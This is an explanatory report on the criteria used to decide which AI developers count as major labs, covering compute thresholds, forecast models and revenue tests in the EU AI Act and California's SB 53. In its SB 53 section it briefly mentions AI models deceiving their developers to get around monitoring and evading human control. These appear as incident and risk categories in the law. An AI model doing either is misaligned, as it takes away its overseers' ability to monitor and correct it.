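# Which AI developers count as major labs: the criteria used in forecasts, laws and safety commitments

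## Why the boundary has to be drawn, and the ways of drawing it

"Major AI lab" is a common name for the few organisations that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, but it has no agreed definition. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are on almost every list, but the lists differ on which others to include. This does little harm in ordinary conversation. It causes more difficulty in forecasts, laws and safety pledges, where money, legal duties or a public promise can depend on whether a particular company counts as a major lab.

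A forecast might say that "a major AI lab will announce X this year". The forecasting site Metaculus asked a question close to this in *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people across the whole range of mental work. The question drew 107 forecasters and resolved No.

The same sentence would have been harder to settle in 2026. That September, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared that OpenAI's new model Astra had achieved AGI. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he had already made two such declarations. In one of them, in March, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman "I think we've achieved AGI". *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Fridman had offered him an odd test, which was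 whether an AI could build a technology business worth $1 billion.

Nvidia sells chips to AI developers and also trains its own models. If that makes it a major AI lab, then a major AI lab announced AGI in 2026. If it is only a supplier, Huang was praising a customer's product and his statement doesn't count. The Metaculus wording avoids part of this problem because it requires a lab to claim that it developed AGI itself, and Astra belongs to OpenAI. The looser sentence has no such requirement, so whether Huang's statement counts depends on how "lab" is defined, which more reporting about Astra would not settle.

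### What a badly drawn boundary costs

If a forecasting question doesn't clearly define a major lab, people may dispute how it resolves. On the play-money prediction site Manifold, one user wrote the question *Will xAI AI be a Major AI Lab by 2025?* about Elon Musk's AI company. It would resolve Yes if people commonly perceived xAI as "in the same tier as OpenAI, DeepMind, and Anthropic" on January 1, 2025. The user said he would weigh funding, technical breakthroughs, new models, mainstream products, media mentions, the chief executive's presence at meetings with world leaders, and anything else that seemed relevant.

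Traders in a Manifold thread disagreed about whether xAI was a major lab. One pointed to its computing cluster, the largest publicly known, and to a valuation close to Anthropic's. Others replied that hardly anyone used its products. Another searched for research papers and found one with a single author who listed xAI as an affiliation. Someone else reasoned that because the question did not list Meta, Meta must not qualify, and so xAI could not either. One commenter thought that xAI was definitely a major lab but that the question should still resolve No. Two people proposed firmer tests: a count of well-cited papers at good conferences, which would have counted against xAI at the time, and rank on a public leaderboard, which would have favoured it, since one trader had it third among model makers.

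When the date arrived, the author apologised for the delay and said he would consult people who knew better. A large holder of Yes shares had already complained that the price no longer depended on xAI at all, only on guesses about how the author would rule. That is a loss, because such a market is useful only if its price carries information about the world.

A definition that is too broad makes small firms pay for lawyers and audits meant for giants, while one that is too narrow can leave the developer of a dangerous model without obligations. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who wrote up a series of expert workshops in 2023, add that heavier obligations give developers more reason to arrange their affairs to avoid being covered. They compare this to American banking, where institutions must report transactions above $10,000 and many customers respond by splitting a large payment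 into several smaller ones. They also warn that powerful incumbents may shape the rules in their own favor, which gives smaller firms a reason to care about the wording even when the threshold seems far above them.

The author of a pledge or joint announcement runs a milder risk, that of making a false claim about "the industry". Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #197* that in December 2026 Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle joined the US government in urging a rapid move to encryption that a quantum computer could not break. A headline attributing this to "the AI industry" would be misleading, because the group left out Meta, xAI and Nvidia but included Cloudflare, which is best known for protecting websites. This hardly matters for a statement on encryption, but the companies missing from a pledge to stop training under certain conditions could determine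 whether the pledge works.

### What the words mean

The AI models discussed here each consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Training sets these weights. A computer uses the model to predict what comes next in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of words. Developers then usually train the model further on particular tasks and on examples of good behaviour.

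A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOPs, used to train it. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. Because the totals are so large, people write them as powers of ten and compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach 10^26, the cut-off in California's law on frontier AI. Ten thousand such chips would need a little under four months, and a run one order of magnitude smaller would take them less than twelve days.

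"Lab", "developer" and "company" have overlapping but different meanings. Werner, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, observes that "lab" implies research, while "AI company" means only that the business involves AI somehow, so a firm that puts its own interface on top of ChatGPT counts as one. The objection to "lab" is that OpenAI and Anthropic now have customers and sales forces, which few laboratories do. "Developer" is the most neutral of the three and means whoever trains the model, whether a business, a university or a government institute. "Company" properly means the legal entity that signs contracts and pays fines. All three words are needed to describe Google DeepMind, which is a lab and a developer, but the company that answers for it is Google, or Google's parent Alphabet.

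"Frontier" refers to the capability level of the best general-purpose models at a given time, though *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) finds no single agreed definition of "frontier AI".

### The choices behind every criterion

Anyone drawing the boundary has to either name companies or state a test. A list of names is quick to apply because nobody has to measure anything, but it can go out of date, and writers who sense this tend to leave it open-ended. For example, a Manifold question about whether some developer had privately thought, before October 2023, that it already had AGI covers "a major AI lab (OpenAI, Deepmind, Anthropic, etc)". Because of the "etc", whoever resolves the question still has to decide which other developers count.

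An acquisition can also make it unclear what a lab's name refers to. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, according to *xAI*, by the investor data site Sacra. That same month, traders argued about the effect on Manifold's *Will Elon Musk's AI Company (xAI) exceed OpenAI in valuation*. Some said the merged company was now "Elon Musk's AI company" and should count at its full value. Others said the phrase no longer referred to anything and the honest choice was to cancel the question. The question's creator ruled that only the part of the valuation due to xAI's own operations would count. A trader then asked how he would divide the revenue from a rocket that carries AI satellites, and he answered that public filings and analysts' reports would help. They may, but the trader's worry about three or five years from now seems fair.

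A test based on a stated property can cover companies that did not exist when it was written, but it works only if someone can measure that property. Training compute is appealing largely for this reason. Toner and Fist describe it as relatively easy to define, measure and verify, but they do not think it is sufficient alone, because new methods may use computing power differently or use less of it.

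The test can apply to the model or to the company. A model test uses training compute, scores on standard examinations (benchmarks), or dangerous abilities. It can cover a small organisation that trains one enormous model, but not a rich organisation that has yet to train one. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, are another difficulty for model tests. Toner and Fist note that an advanced system of this sort could pose serious risks, although it is very different from what people usually mean by frontier AI. A company test, or entity-based test, uses revenue, research spending or some other property of the business. A law can combine the two, as California's does by reserving its heaviest duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

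A numerical test also needs a threshold, which may be fixed, such as 10^26 FLOP, or relative to the leader, such as "within a factor of ten of the largest training run". The two can classify the same lab differently as training compute grows. Beneath a question on joint statements by frontier labs, Manifold named Meta, Yandex, Amazon and Hugging Face among the labs that would join the group if their training compute grew about tenfold. If all four grew tenfold while the leaders grew a hundredfold, they would become frontier labs under a fixed threshold but fall further short of a relative one.

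Whether a fixed or a moving threshold is better depends on the rule's purpose. A model does not become less dangerous when someone builds a more dangerous one, which is a reason for a fixed threshold. Toner and Fist acknowledge this appeal but note that a fixed threshold would eventually cover models far behind the best. They prefer one that moves with the most advanced models, where uncertainty is greatest, and they want the regulator to have authority to update the criteria regularly.

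Another choice, which matters mostly to legislators, is whether to start with a narrow test or a broad one. A law can set a narrow test, such as a very high compute threshold, and use further criteria to bring in the cases it misses. Or it can cover many firms and let them qualify for exemptions. American copyright law takes the second approach. It exposes a wide range of companies to liability, then protects those that behave responsibly, for instance by running a system for taking down infringing copies.

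None of these designs is free of error. A rule can be over-inclusive, covering developers it was not meant for, or under-inclusive, missing developers it was meant for. A safety law addressed to every "AI company" would bind Werner's firm, which has the ChatGPT interface but has trained no models. A pledge that bound only OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic would place no limits on what Meta trains. Moving a single threshold usually reduces one error but increases the other, which is why rule makers so often use two conditions.

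### Eight companies to try the criteria on

A criterion is easiest to judge by applying it to particular companies, including some that are hard to classify. OpenAI is clearly a major lab, so a criterion that excludes it has failed. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's newest model on one broad index of capability, as Zvi reported in *AI #195*.

Meta and Nvidia are hard to classify because of their size. Meta trains general-purpose models and released its latest, Muse Wonder, in October 2026, according to Zvi's *AI #190*. But most of its money comes from advertising on Facebook and Instagram, which it owns, so company-wide figures are a poor measure of its AI work. Nvidia's figures are even more misleading. Roytburg puts its revenue for a single quarter at $96 billion, nearly all from selling hardware to others. But Nvidia also trains models, and in October 2026 it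 was set to buy Reflection, a start-up that builds them.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, would have been a fairly easy case as a separate company. Inside SpaceX it raises the question of whose revenue, whose spending and whose signature one should look at.

Mistral, in Paris, is the best-known European developer of general-purpose models but is much smaller than its American rivals. This makes it a useful case for checking whether a criterion measures importance within a region or only worldwide. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, publishes no accounts, so a revenue test is difficult to apply to it. It releases its models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained numbers, run or alter them, and build on its work without asking.

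Safe Superintelligence is the strangest of the eight. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in 2024 with two colleagues. Fortune (2025) quotes its website as promising "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* (2026) estimates that it has raised about $8 billion over three rounds and has roughly 50 staff; Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) put the total raised at $7 billion in August. According to a separate FutureSearch (2026) forecast, the company had released no model, product or paper in the 29 months to November 14, 2026, so outsiders can't test its models or count its sales. Its funding and early access to Nvidia's next generation of hardware still make it hard to dismiss, and FutureSearch considers it the most credible challenger among the new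 start-ups.

The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi is a government research institute that trains the Falcon models. Because it has state backing, its revenue is a poor guide to what it can afford to build.

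## How much computing power a developer used in training

Lawmakers who want to single out the major labs usually start with training compute, mostly for practical reasons. A developer can work out the figure before a training run ends, and often before it begins, because a large run means reserving thousands of chips for months. Capability and revenue can only be measured later, once there is a model to test or customers to pay for it. The EU's AI Act relies on developers having this early knowledge. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that under the Act's recitals (the explanatory passages before its articles), developers should know in advance that a model will cross the compute threshold.

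Training costs also rise with compute. When Toner and Fist wrote up their workshops, the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars to train, so a high compute threshold excluded small developers without requiring a separate definition of "small".

Compute has also tracked capability. Researchers have found "scaling laws", under which a model's prediction errors shrink predictably as developers add compute and data. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains that these laws let companies, and in principle regulators, forecast roughly how good a model will be from the compute and data used to train it. Toner and Fist add that the correlation between compute and capability holds for a given type of model.

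Training compute is also an attractive criterion because large training runs are hard to hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that they need physical sites that draw a great deal of power, and that governments can restrict who buys the chips. Neither is true of algorithms, which can be sent by email.

### Estimating the number

The usual estimate for a language model is:

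training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are also called weights. A token is a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes for each weight and each token. Two of them occur when the model predicts the next token, as the computer multiplies the weight by an incoming number and adds the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the weight takes about four more.

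"Active" matters because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. Most of the weights therefore go unused for any given token.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters, all active, on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the European threshold of 10^25 and below the American one of 10^26. Training a model with a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, on an assumed 20 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × (4.9 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^13), or about 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is below both thresholds and about a sixth of the first model's compute, even though the second model is larger and was trained on more text.

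The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) cite compute's combination of model size and training data in a single number as one reason for using it. Lawmakers therefore need only one threshold. The Commission acknowledges in the same passage that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

The other method estimates computing power from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their peak speed, the share of that speed they actually reach, and the length of the run. According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, developers in Europe may use either method if the result is accurate to within 30%. A model whose true figure is 9 × 10^24 could therefore be estimated at 1.17 × 10^25, above the 10^25 threshold. The margin doesn't matter for models well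 above or below the threshold.

Outsiders' estimates have a larger error. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts the peak speed of Nvidia's H100 chip at about 990 trillion operations a second in a common number format, and assumes that developers reach between 20% and 60% of that peak. If a developer ran 20,000 of these chips for 100 days, the run would use 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% of peak and just over 10^26 at 60%. An outsider who knew the exact number of chips and days still could not tell whether the run had crossed the American threshold, but the developer could tell from its own logs.

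### The American figure and its relatives

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, made the 10^26 figure prominent. It required developers training a model with more than 10^26 operations to report to the federal government. A second threshold covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second and, as Ansari notes, network links faster than 100 gigabits a second. A cluster of that size running at its maximum would reach the training threshold in under twelve days. The drafters meant both thresholds to apply only until the Secretary of Commerce set better ones.

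When President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, no model in Epoch's dataset had crossed 10^26. The first to do so was xAI's Grok-3, released the following month. The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, used an estimated 5 × 10^25, and Google announced it that December, after the order. The order therefore set its threshold well above any model available when it was issued, so that it would apply to the next generation of models.

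The order is no longer in force, but other rules have used its threshold of 10^26. The Biden administration included it in the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, a set of export rules that the Trump administration abandoned that May, and California's legislature put it into the state's law on frontier AI. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also imposes safety duties based on cumulative training compute, and the government's 2025 draft decree set the threshold at 10^26.

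Britain has no threshold. Its AI Security Institute tests models before release by agreement with the developers. Ansari observes that this avoids the problem of a number going out of date, but it depends on the developers continuing to agree.

### What the European threshold sets off

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and a more elaborate procedure for applying it. The procedure covers only general-purpose models, which the European Commission also uses compute to help identify. Its indicative test is whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. By the formula above, a model with one billion parameters would reach 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens. The test has exceptions in both directions. For example, the Commission says a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, even if its developer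 used 10^24 FLOP to train it.

EU law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which make it a model "with systemic risk". The European Commission's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under the same recital, the total includes all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, including the first long phase of training (pre-training), the generation of artificial training data, and later fine-tuning. A separate rule covers developers who modify somebody else's model.

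The developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks it poses across the EU. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Developers who release their weights openly are not exempt from these duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission enforces them with fines from 2 August 2026, though developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

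Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. If the developer fails to do so and the Commission finds out, the Commission can classify the model anyway.

When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The duties apply from the moment the model crosses the compute threshold until the Commission informs the developer that it accepts the argument, and they continue if the Commission rejects it. A developer therefore takes a risk if it puts off the safety work because it expects to win the argument.

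The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The criteria, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces, include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the kinds of input and output, and the model's reach. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to meet the reach criterion. The developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it current.

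*Article 51* requires the European Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance because algorithms or hardware have improved. The Commission has also said that it could add further thresholds.

The AI Act's consolidated text still set the threshold at 10^25 on 27 July 2026. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note, seen by the news service MLex, that apparently listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Two months later, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to raise the threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically.

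There is pressure to update the threshold because the Act targets the most advanced models, a category that shifts as the field advances, but bases its presumption on a fixed amount of computing power. The threshold matched the target reasonably well at first. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) described models with systemic risk as the work of "a handful of companies". By April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

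### Forecasts of how many models will qualify

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates how many models will exceed training compute thresholds. Kumar and Manning fitted their method to 296 models from 2017 to 2023, drawn from Epoch's database of notable models. The database covers models that are highly cited, expensive, widely used, historically important or the best of their time.

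Kumar and Manning first projected the total compute available for AI. Compute used to train the models in the database had grown 6.3-fold a year, while Romeo Dean had separately forecast 3.4-fold growth for all AI workloads. They gave Dean's figure three times the weight of the other, a weighting they call subjective, and arrived at about 4.1-fold. They then assigned 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

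Kumar and Manning next divided the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90% of it, and models ten to a hundred times smaller than the largest used most of the rest. Kumar and Manning assumed that this pattern would persist. They also had to guess how much of the year's total the largest single run would use, and let that share vary from about 5% to 50%. They drew models at random until each size band had used up its compute, counted the models above each threshold, and repeated this 1,000 times.

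They forecast that by the end of 2028, between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP (median 165) and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26 FLOP (median 81). Both ranges are 90% intervals. They also expect the number of newly qualifying models to rise every year, so a regulator with enough staff for 2026 would have too few in 2028.

Kumar and Manning checked the method by running it for 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside its 90% interval. This is limited support, because the data they used to fit the method included those years and some intervals were wide. For models above 10^23 in 2023, the interval ran from 36 to 128 and the observed count was 54.

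The forecast also includes some models that EU rules will not cover, such as those available only in China, and regulation may discourage some releases. The database omits models that never became notable, which lowers the count, but this matters much less near the frontier than far below it.

Epoch AI published a projection a month later, in May 2025. The two forecasts are fairly close for the near future but then diverge. Epoch's median is around 30 models above 10^26 at the start of 2027, against Kumar and Manning's 24 at the end of 2026. A year later, the figures are 80 and 47. Epoch projects more than 200 by 2030, though its alternative scenarios range from about 60 to more than 500. Part of the difference probably comes from growth rates. Epoch assumes that the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, while Kumar and Manning assume that total AI compute grows more slowly and that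 a shrinking share of it goes to training. Both forecasts rest on the same database, so their near-term agreement is limited evidence that they are right.

The number of models a developer has trained also depends on what counts as one model. Epoch counts each new large training run once. It therefore treats DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as a single model, because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that counted every released variant separately would get a higher total.

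These figures are counts of models, not labs. A developer that releases three qualifying models a year adds twelve to the total over four years, so 165 models could come from a couple of dozen companies or from a hundred. Epoch lists forecasting the number of developers as a priority for future work.

Kumar and Manning come closest to one in their assumption about the largest run. If that run takes half of the year's training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale, and if it takes 5%, up to twenty can. They expect the number to grow, but their range is wide enough to include both cases.

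### A threshold that moves with the largest run

A relative threshold avoids the growing count of models that comes with a fixed one. It covers any model trained with at least a chosen fraction of the compute used in the largest training run so far. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the cut-off is 5 × 10^25 FLOP at one-tenth and 5 × 10^24 FLOP at one-hundredth.

The 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, at 3.6 × 10^25, fails the factor-of-ten test even though it is well over the European threshold. The trillion-parameter model from those examples, at 5.9 × 10^24, passes the factor-of-a-hundred test despite being under both fixed thresholds. If the largest run grew to 5 × 10^27, both models would fail both tests.

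Kumar and Manning projected that the median number of models released each year within a factor of ten of the largest training run would stay between 14 and 16 from 2025 to 2028, though the 90% intervals run from 6 or 7 models to as many as 35. These are annual counts, whereas their totals for fixed thresholds are cumulative. Epoch's median for the same measure is 11 a year by 2030, with scenarios from 3 to 56. A regulator could plan more easily around a roughly level number than a rising one. People who write forecasting questions also use definitions based on the largest training run.

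A threshold that depends on the largest existing model is awkward for developers, because a rival's training run can change their duties halfway through a project. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the threshold for three months at a time. The regulator would note the largest existing model at the start of each period and apply the rule to any model trained during that period with at least a tenth as much training compute.

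That still requires the regulator to know the size of the largest run. If the regulator's estimate of that run is three times too high, the cut-off will be three times too high for every developer. A fixed threshold avoids this problem because each developer needs to know only how much computing power it used itself.

### The eight companies

The table applies all four tests to the eight companies, using the assumed largest run of 5 × 10^26. OpenAI's figure comes from the database that Kumar and Manning used, and xAI's comes from Epoch. The other four come from applying the formula to the parameter and token counts that the developers published. Most of the models date from 2023 and 2024, when developers released these details more often, so the table shows how the tests work and is not a current ranking.

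| Company | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Within a factor of 10 | Within a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | Grok-3 (2025) | over 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Nemotron-4 340B (2024) | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No | No | Yes |
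| Mistral | no token counts published | unknown | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| DeepSeek | V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No | No | No |
| Safe Superintelligence | none released | unknown | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Falcon 180B (2023) | 3.8 × 10^24 | No | No | No | No |

OpenAI fails two of the tests because the data is old. The table's most recent OpenAI model is GPT-4o, which is not the company's latest. Anyone who applies a compute test using public sources will have the same problem.

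Nvidia passes a compute test even though it mainly sells chips, because a model it trained in 2024 would have exceeded the European threshold. Mistral could fall on either side. Its Mistral Large 2, from 2024, has 123 billion parameters and would have crossed 10^25 if trained on about 13.6 trillion tokens, but the company did not say how many it used. Outsiders cannot tell whether Safe Superintelligence has used a great deal of computing power in training or very little.

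Falcon 180B took slightly more compute to train than DeepSeek-V3, so a test based on compute alone ranks the Abu Dhabi institute that built Falcon just ahead of DeepSeek, even though V3 was far more capable. V3 came out about fifteen months later, activated only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and was trained on more than four times as much text.

### Where compute and capability part

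Age explains much of a gap like the one between Falcon and V3, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computation. Epoch AI cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 1.8 and 5.3 a year. At the slowest rate, a level that once took 10^26 FLOP would take 10^25 after almost four years. At the fastest rate, the same drop would happen in less than a year and a half. So the models just below a fixed threshold become more capable each year, while the number of models above it also grows.

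Reasoning models, which work through a question at length before answering, raise a different problem. Much of their skill comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small, cheap reasoning model from September 2024, did far better at competition mathematics than the larger GPT-4o.

Caputo argues that such models undermine laws that assume bigger pre-training runs drive progress. If progress comes from elsewhere, more companies can reach the frontier, and the compute threshold identifies the wrong ones. He was writing in early 2025, when several leading labs had reportedly found their latest large runs disappointing, and he acknowledged that others disputed this reading.

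The EU's definition addresses part of the objection because it counts all computation meant to improve a model before deployment, which includes reinforcement learning. It does not cover the computing power a finished model uses while it processes a customer's question, and Caputo says the phrase "used for its training" would have to be stretched quite far to include it. Reinforcement learning also makes the total harder for outsiders to estimate. The simple formula requires only a count of the tokens the model read, but in reinforcement learning the model generates many attempts at each problem, and developers rarely disclose how many.

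The formula leaves out the computing power used to generate artificial training data, which can push a model over a threshold. Running a finished model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, because the weights are not being adjusted. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model writes 6 trillion of the 20 trillion tokens used to train the model with 49 billion active parameters. Writing them takes 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding the 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP used in training brings the smaller model's total to 1.07 × 10^25, just over the European threshold.

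This is a form of distillation, in which a smaller model is trained on the output of a larger one and gains some of its ability with relatively little compute. On a natural reading of the recital, the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model does not count towards the smaller model's total, although much of the smaller model's ability may come from the larger one. If the larger model belongs to another company, the developer may not know its size and so be unable to work out how much compute was used to generate the text. The Commission could still designate a distilled model below the threshold, but it would first have to notice the model.

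The largest training run may not produce the best model. Epoch's researchers estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier, though GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI had put more of its effort into the later stages of training. A rule that identified the leader by the largest run would have selected the less capable model. A rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run avoids this problem, because it still includes a model that used somewhat less compute.

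Secrecy may be the more serious problem for anyone outside government. Epoch AI found that developers had been publishing fewer details of their training, and it had compute figures for only 44 of the 70 new notable models it recorded for 2023. The leading closed models of 2026, such as OpenAI's Astra, have no reliable public estimates of their training compute. A forecaster who used compute to decide which labs counted as major in 2026 would be relying on guesses about the most important companies.

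Regulators can demand the figures, but Ansari notes that the American, European and British approaches all rely on developers' own reports, with no independent technical way to check whether a figure is accurate or whether a developer has disclosed every run. A developer could also split one run across several data centres or jurisdictions so that no single report showed all of it.

Cloud companies' billing records could show how much computing power some developers used, because they already list how many chips each customer used and for how long. They don't cover developers that own their data centres. Electricity use is a rougher guide, since a climate simulation can draw as much power as a training run. Meters built into the chips would be better, but Ansari reports estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough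 chips to have them.

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these points but reply that the thresholds were meant only as a first filter. Kumar and Manning, following earlier work by Heim and Koessler, describe them as a way to find models that deserve a closer look. It is acceptable for a first filter to flag some harmless models if someone examines them afterwards, and to miss a few dangerous ones if someone can add them by hand.

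The European procedure works this way, using rebuttal to correct the first kind of mistake and designation to correct the second. This depends on the Commission having enough staff to hear developers' arguments and find the models the threshold missed, and both jobs grow as the threshold ages. A forecasting question that resolves on a compute threshold alone has no second stage. If its author had set the threshold at 10^25 and assessed DeepSeek on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek would not have counted, and nobody would have had the authority to add it.

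## Annual revenue, and the American state laws that use it

Legislators in California, New York and Illinois combined a training-compute threshold with a test of annual revenue so that a start-up that rents enough chips for one very large training run would not be treated the same way as Google. In all three states, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations has a few basic duties, and it has many more if its revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

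The first of the three state laws was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois enacted the third in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes it as using the same core template as the other two.

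### How California sorts developers

SB 53 first requires that a model be a "foundation model", meaning one trained on a broad data set, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A specialised system such as AlphaFold would probably not qualify, however much computing power its developer used.

A foundation model is a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the result is a frontier model, although neither stage alone reaches the threshold. Unlike the European recital, the definition does not mention computing power used to generate synthetic training data.

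Anyone who trains a frontier model is a "frontier developer". A company becomes one when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the computing power threshold. As the definition is worded, the company remains one even if all its later models are small.

A frontier developer becomes a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. An affiliate is any person or company that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under the same control. The revenue of a parent or sister company therefore counts, but an investor's counts only if the investor has control. Revenue counts whether or not it comes from AI or is earned in California.

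A developer has to meet both conditions to reach the upper tier. A supermarket chain with $50 billion in sales has no duties under SB 53 if it has never trained a frontier model, and neither does a firm that only puts its own interface on ChatGPT. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under New York's law either.

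### What each tier has to do

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Developers in the lower tier need only include a way to contact them, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on those uses.

Frontier developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Critical safety incidents include a theft of model weights that leads to injury or death. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

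SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. No frontier developer may make a materially false statement about such a risk, or retaliate against safety staff who report it.

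A large frontier developer must do all of this and also publish a "frontier AI framework". The framework must describe how the company decides whether a model has catastrophic capabilities, what it does if so, how it protects the weights from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. It must also cover the risks of using models inside the company. The developer must review the framework every year and explain any material change within 30 days.

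Its transparency reports must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It must give safety staff a way to raise concerns anonymously.

A large developer must describe its own approach to safety and follow it, but these requirements don't set a standard for how safe a model has to be. If the developer doesn't follow its approach, or fails to publish a required document or report an incident, the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

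These penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that conceals an incident breaks the law but faces no civil penalty under it, although its employees can sue over retaliation. The revenue test therefore determines both how much a developer has to publish and whether the state can fine it. New York and Illinois restrict their main penalties in the same way.

### How the line moved

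In 2024, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, and convened a group of experts to propose an alternative. SB 53 drew on their report. In early July 2025, SB 53 still defined a "large developer" by compute alone, as anyone who had trained at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations.

The revenue test in SB 53 came from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Its analysis for a July 16 hearing, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), proposed adding a $100 million threshold "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups".

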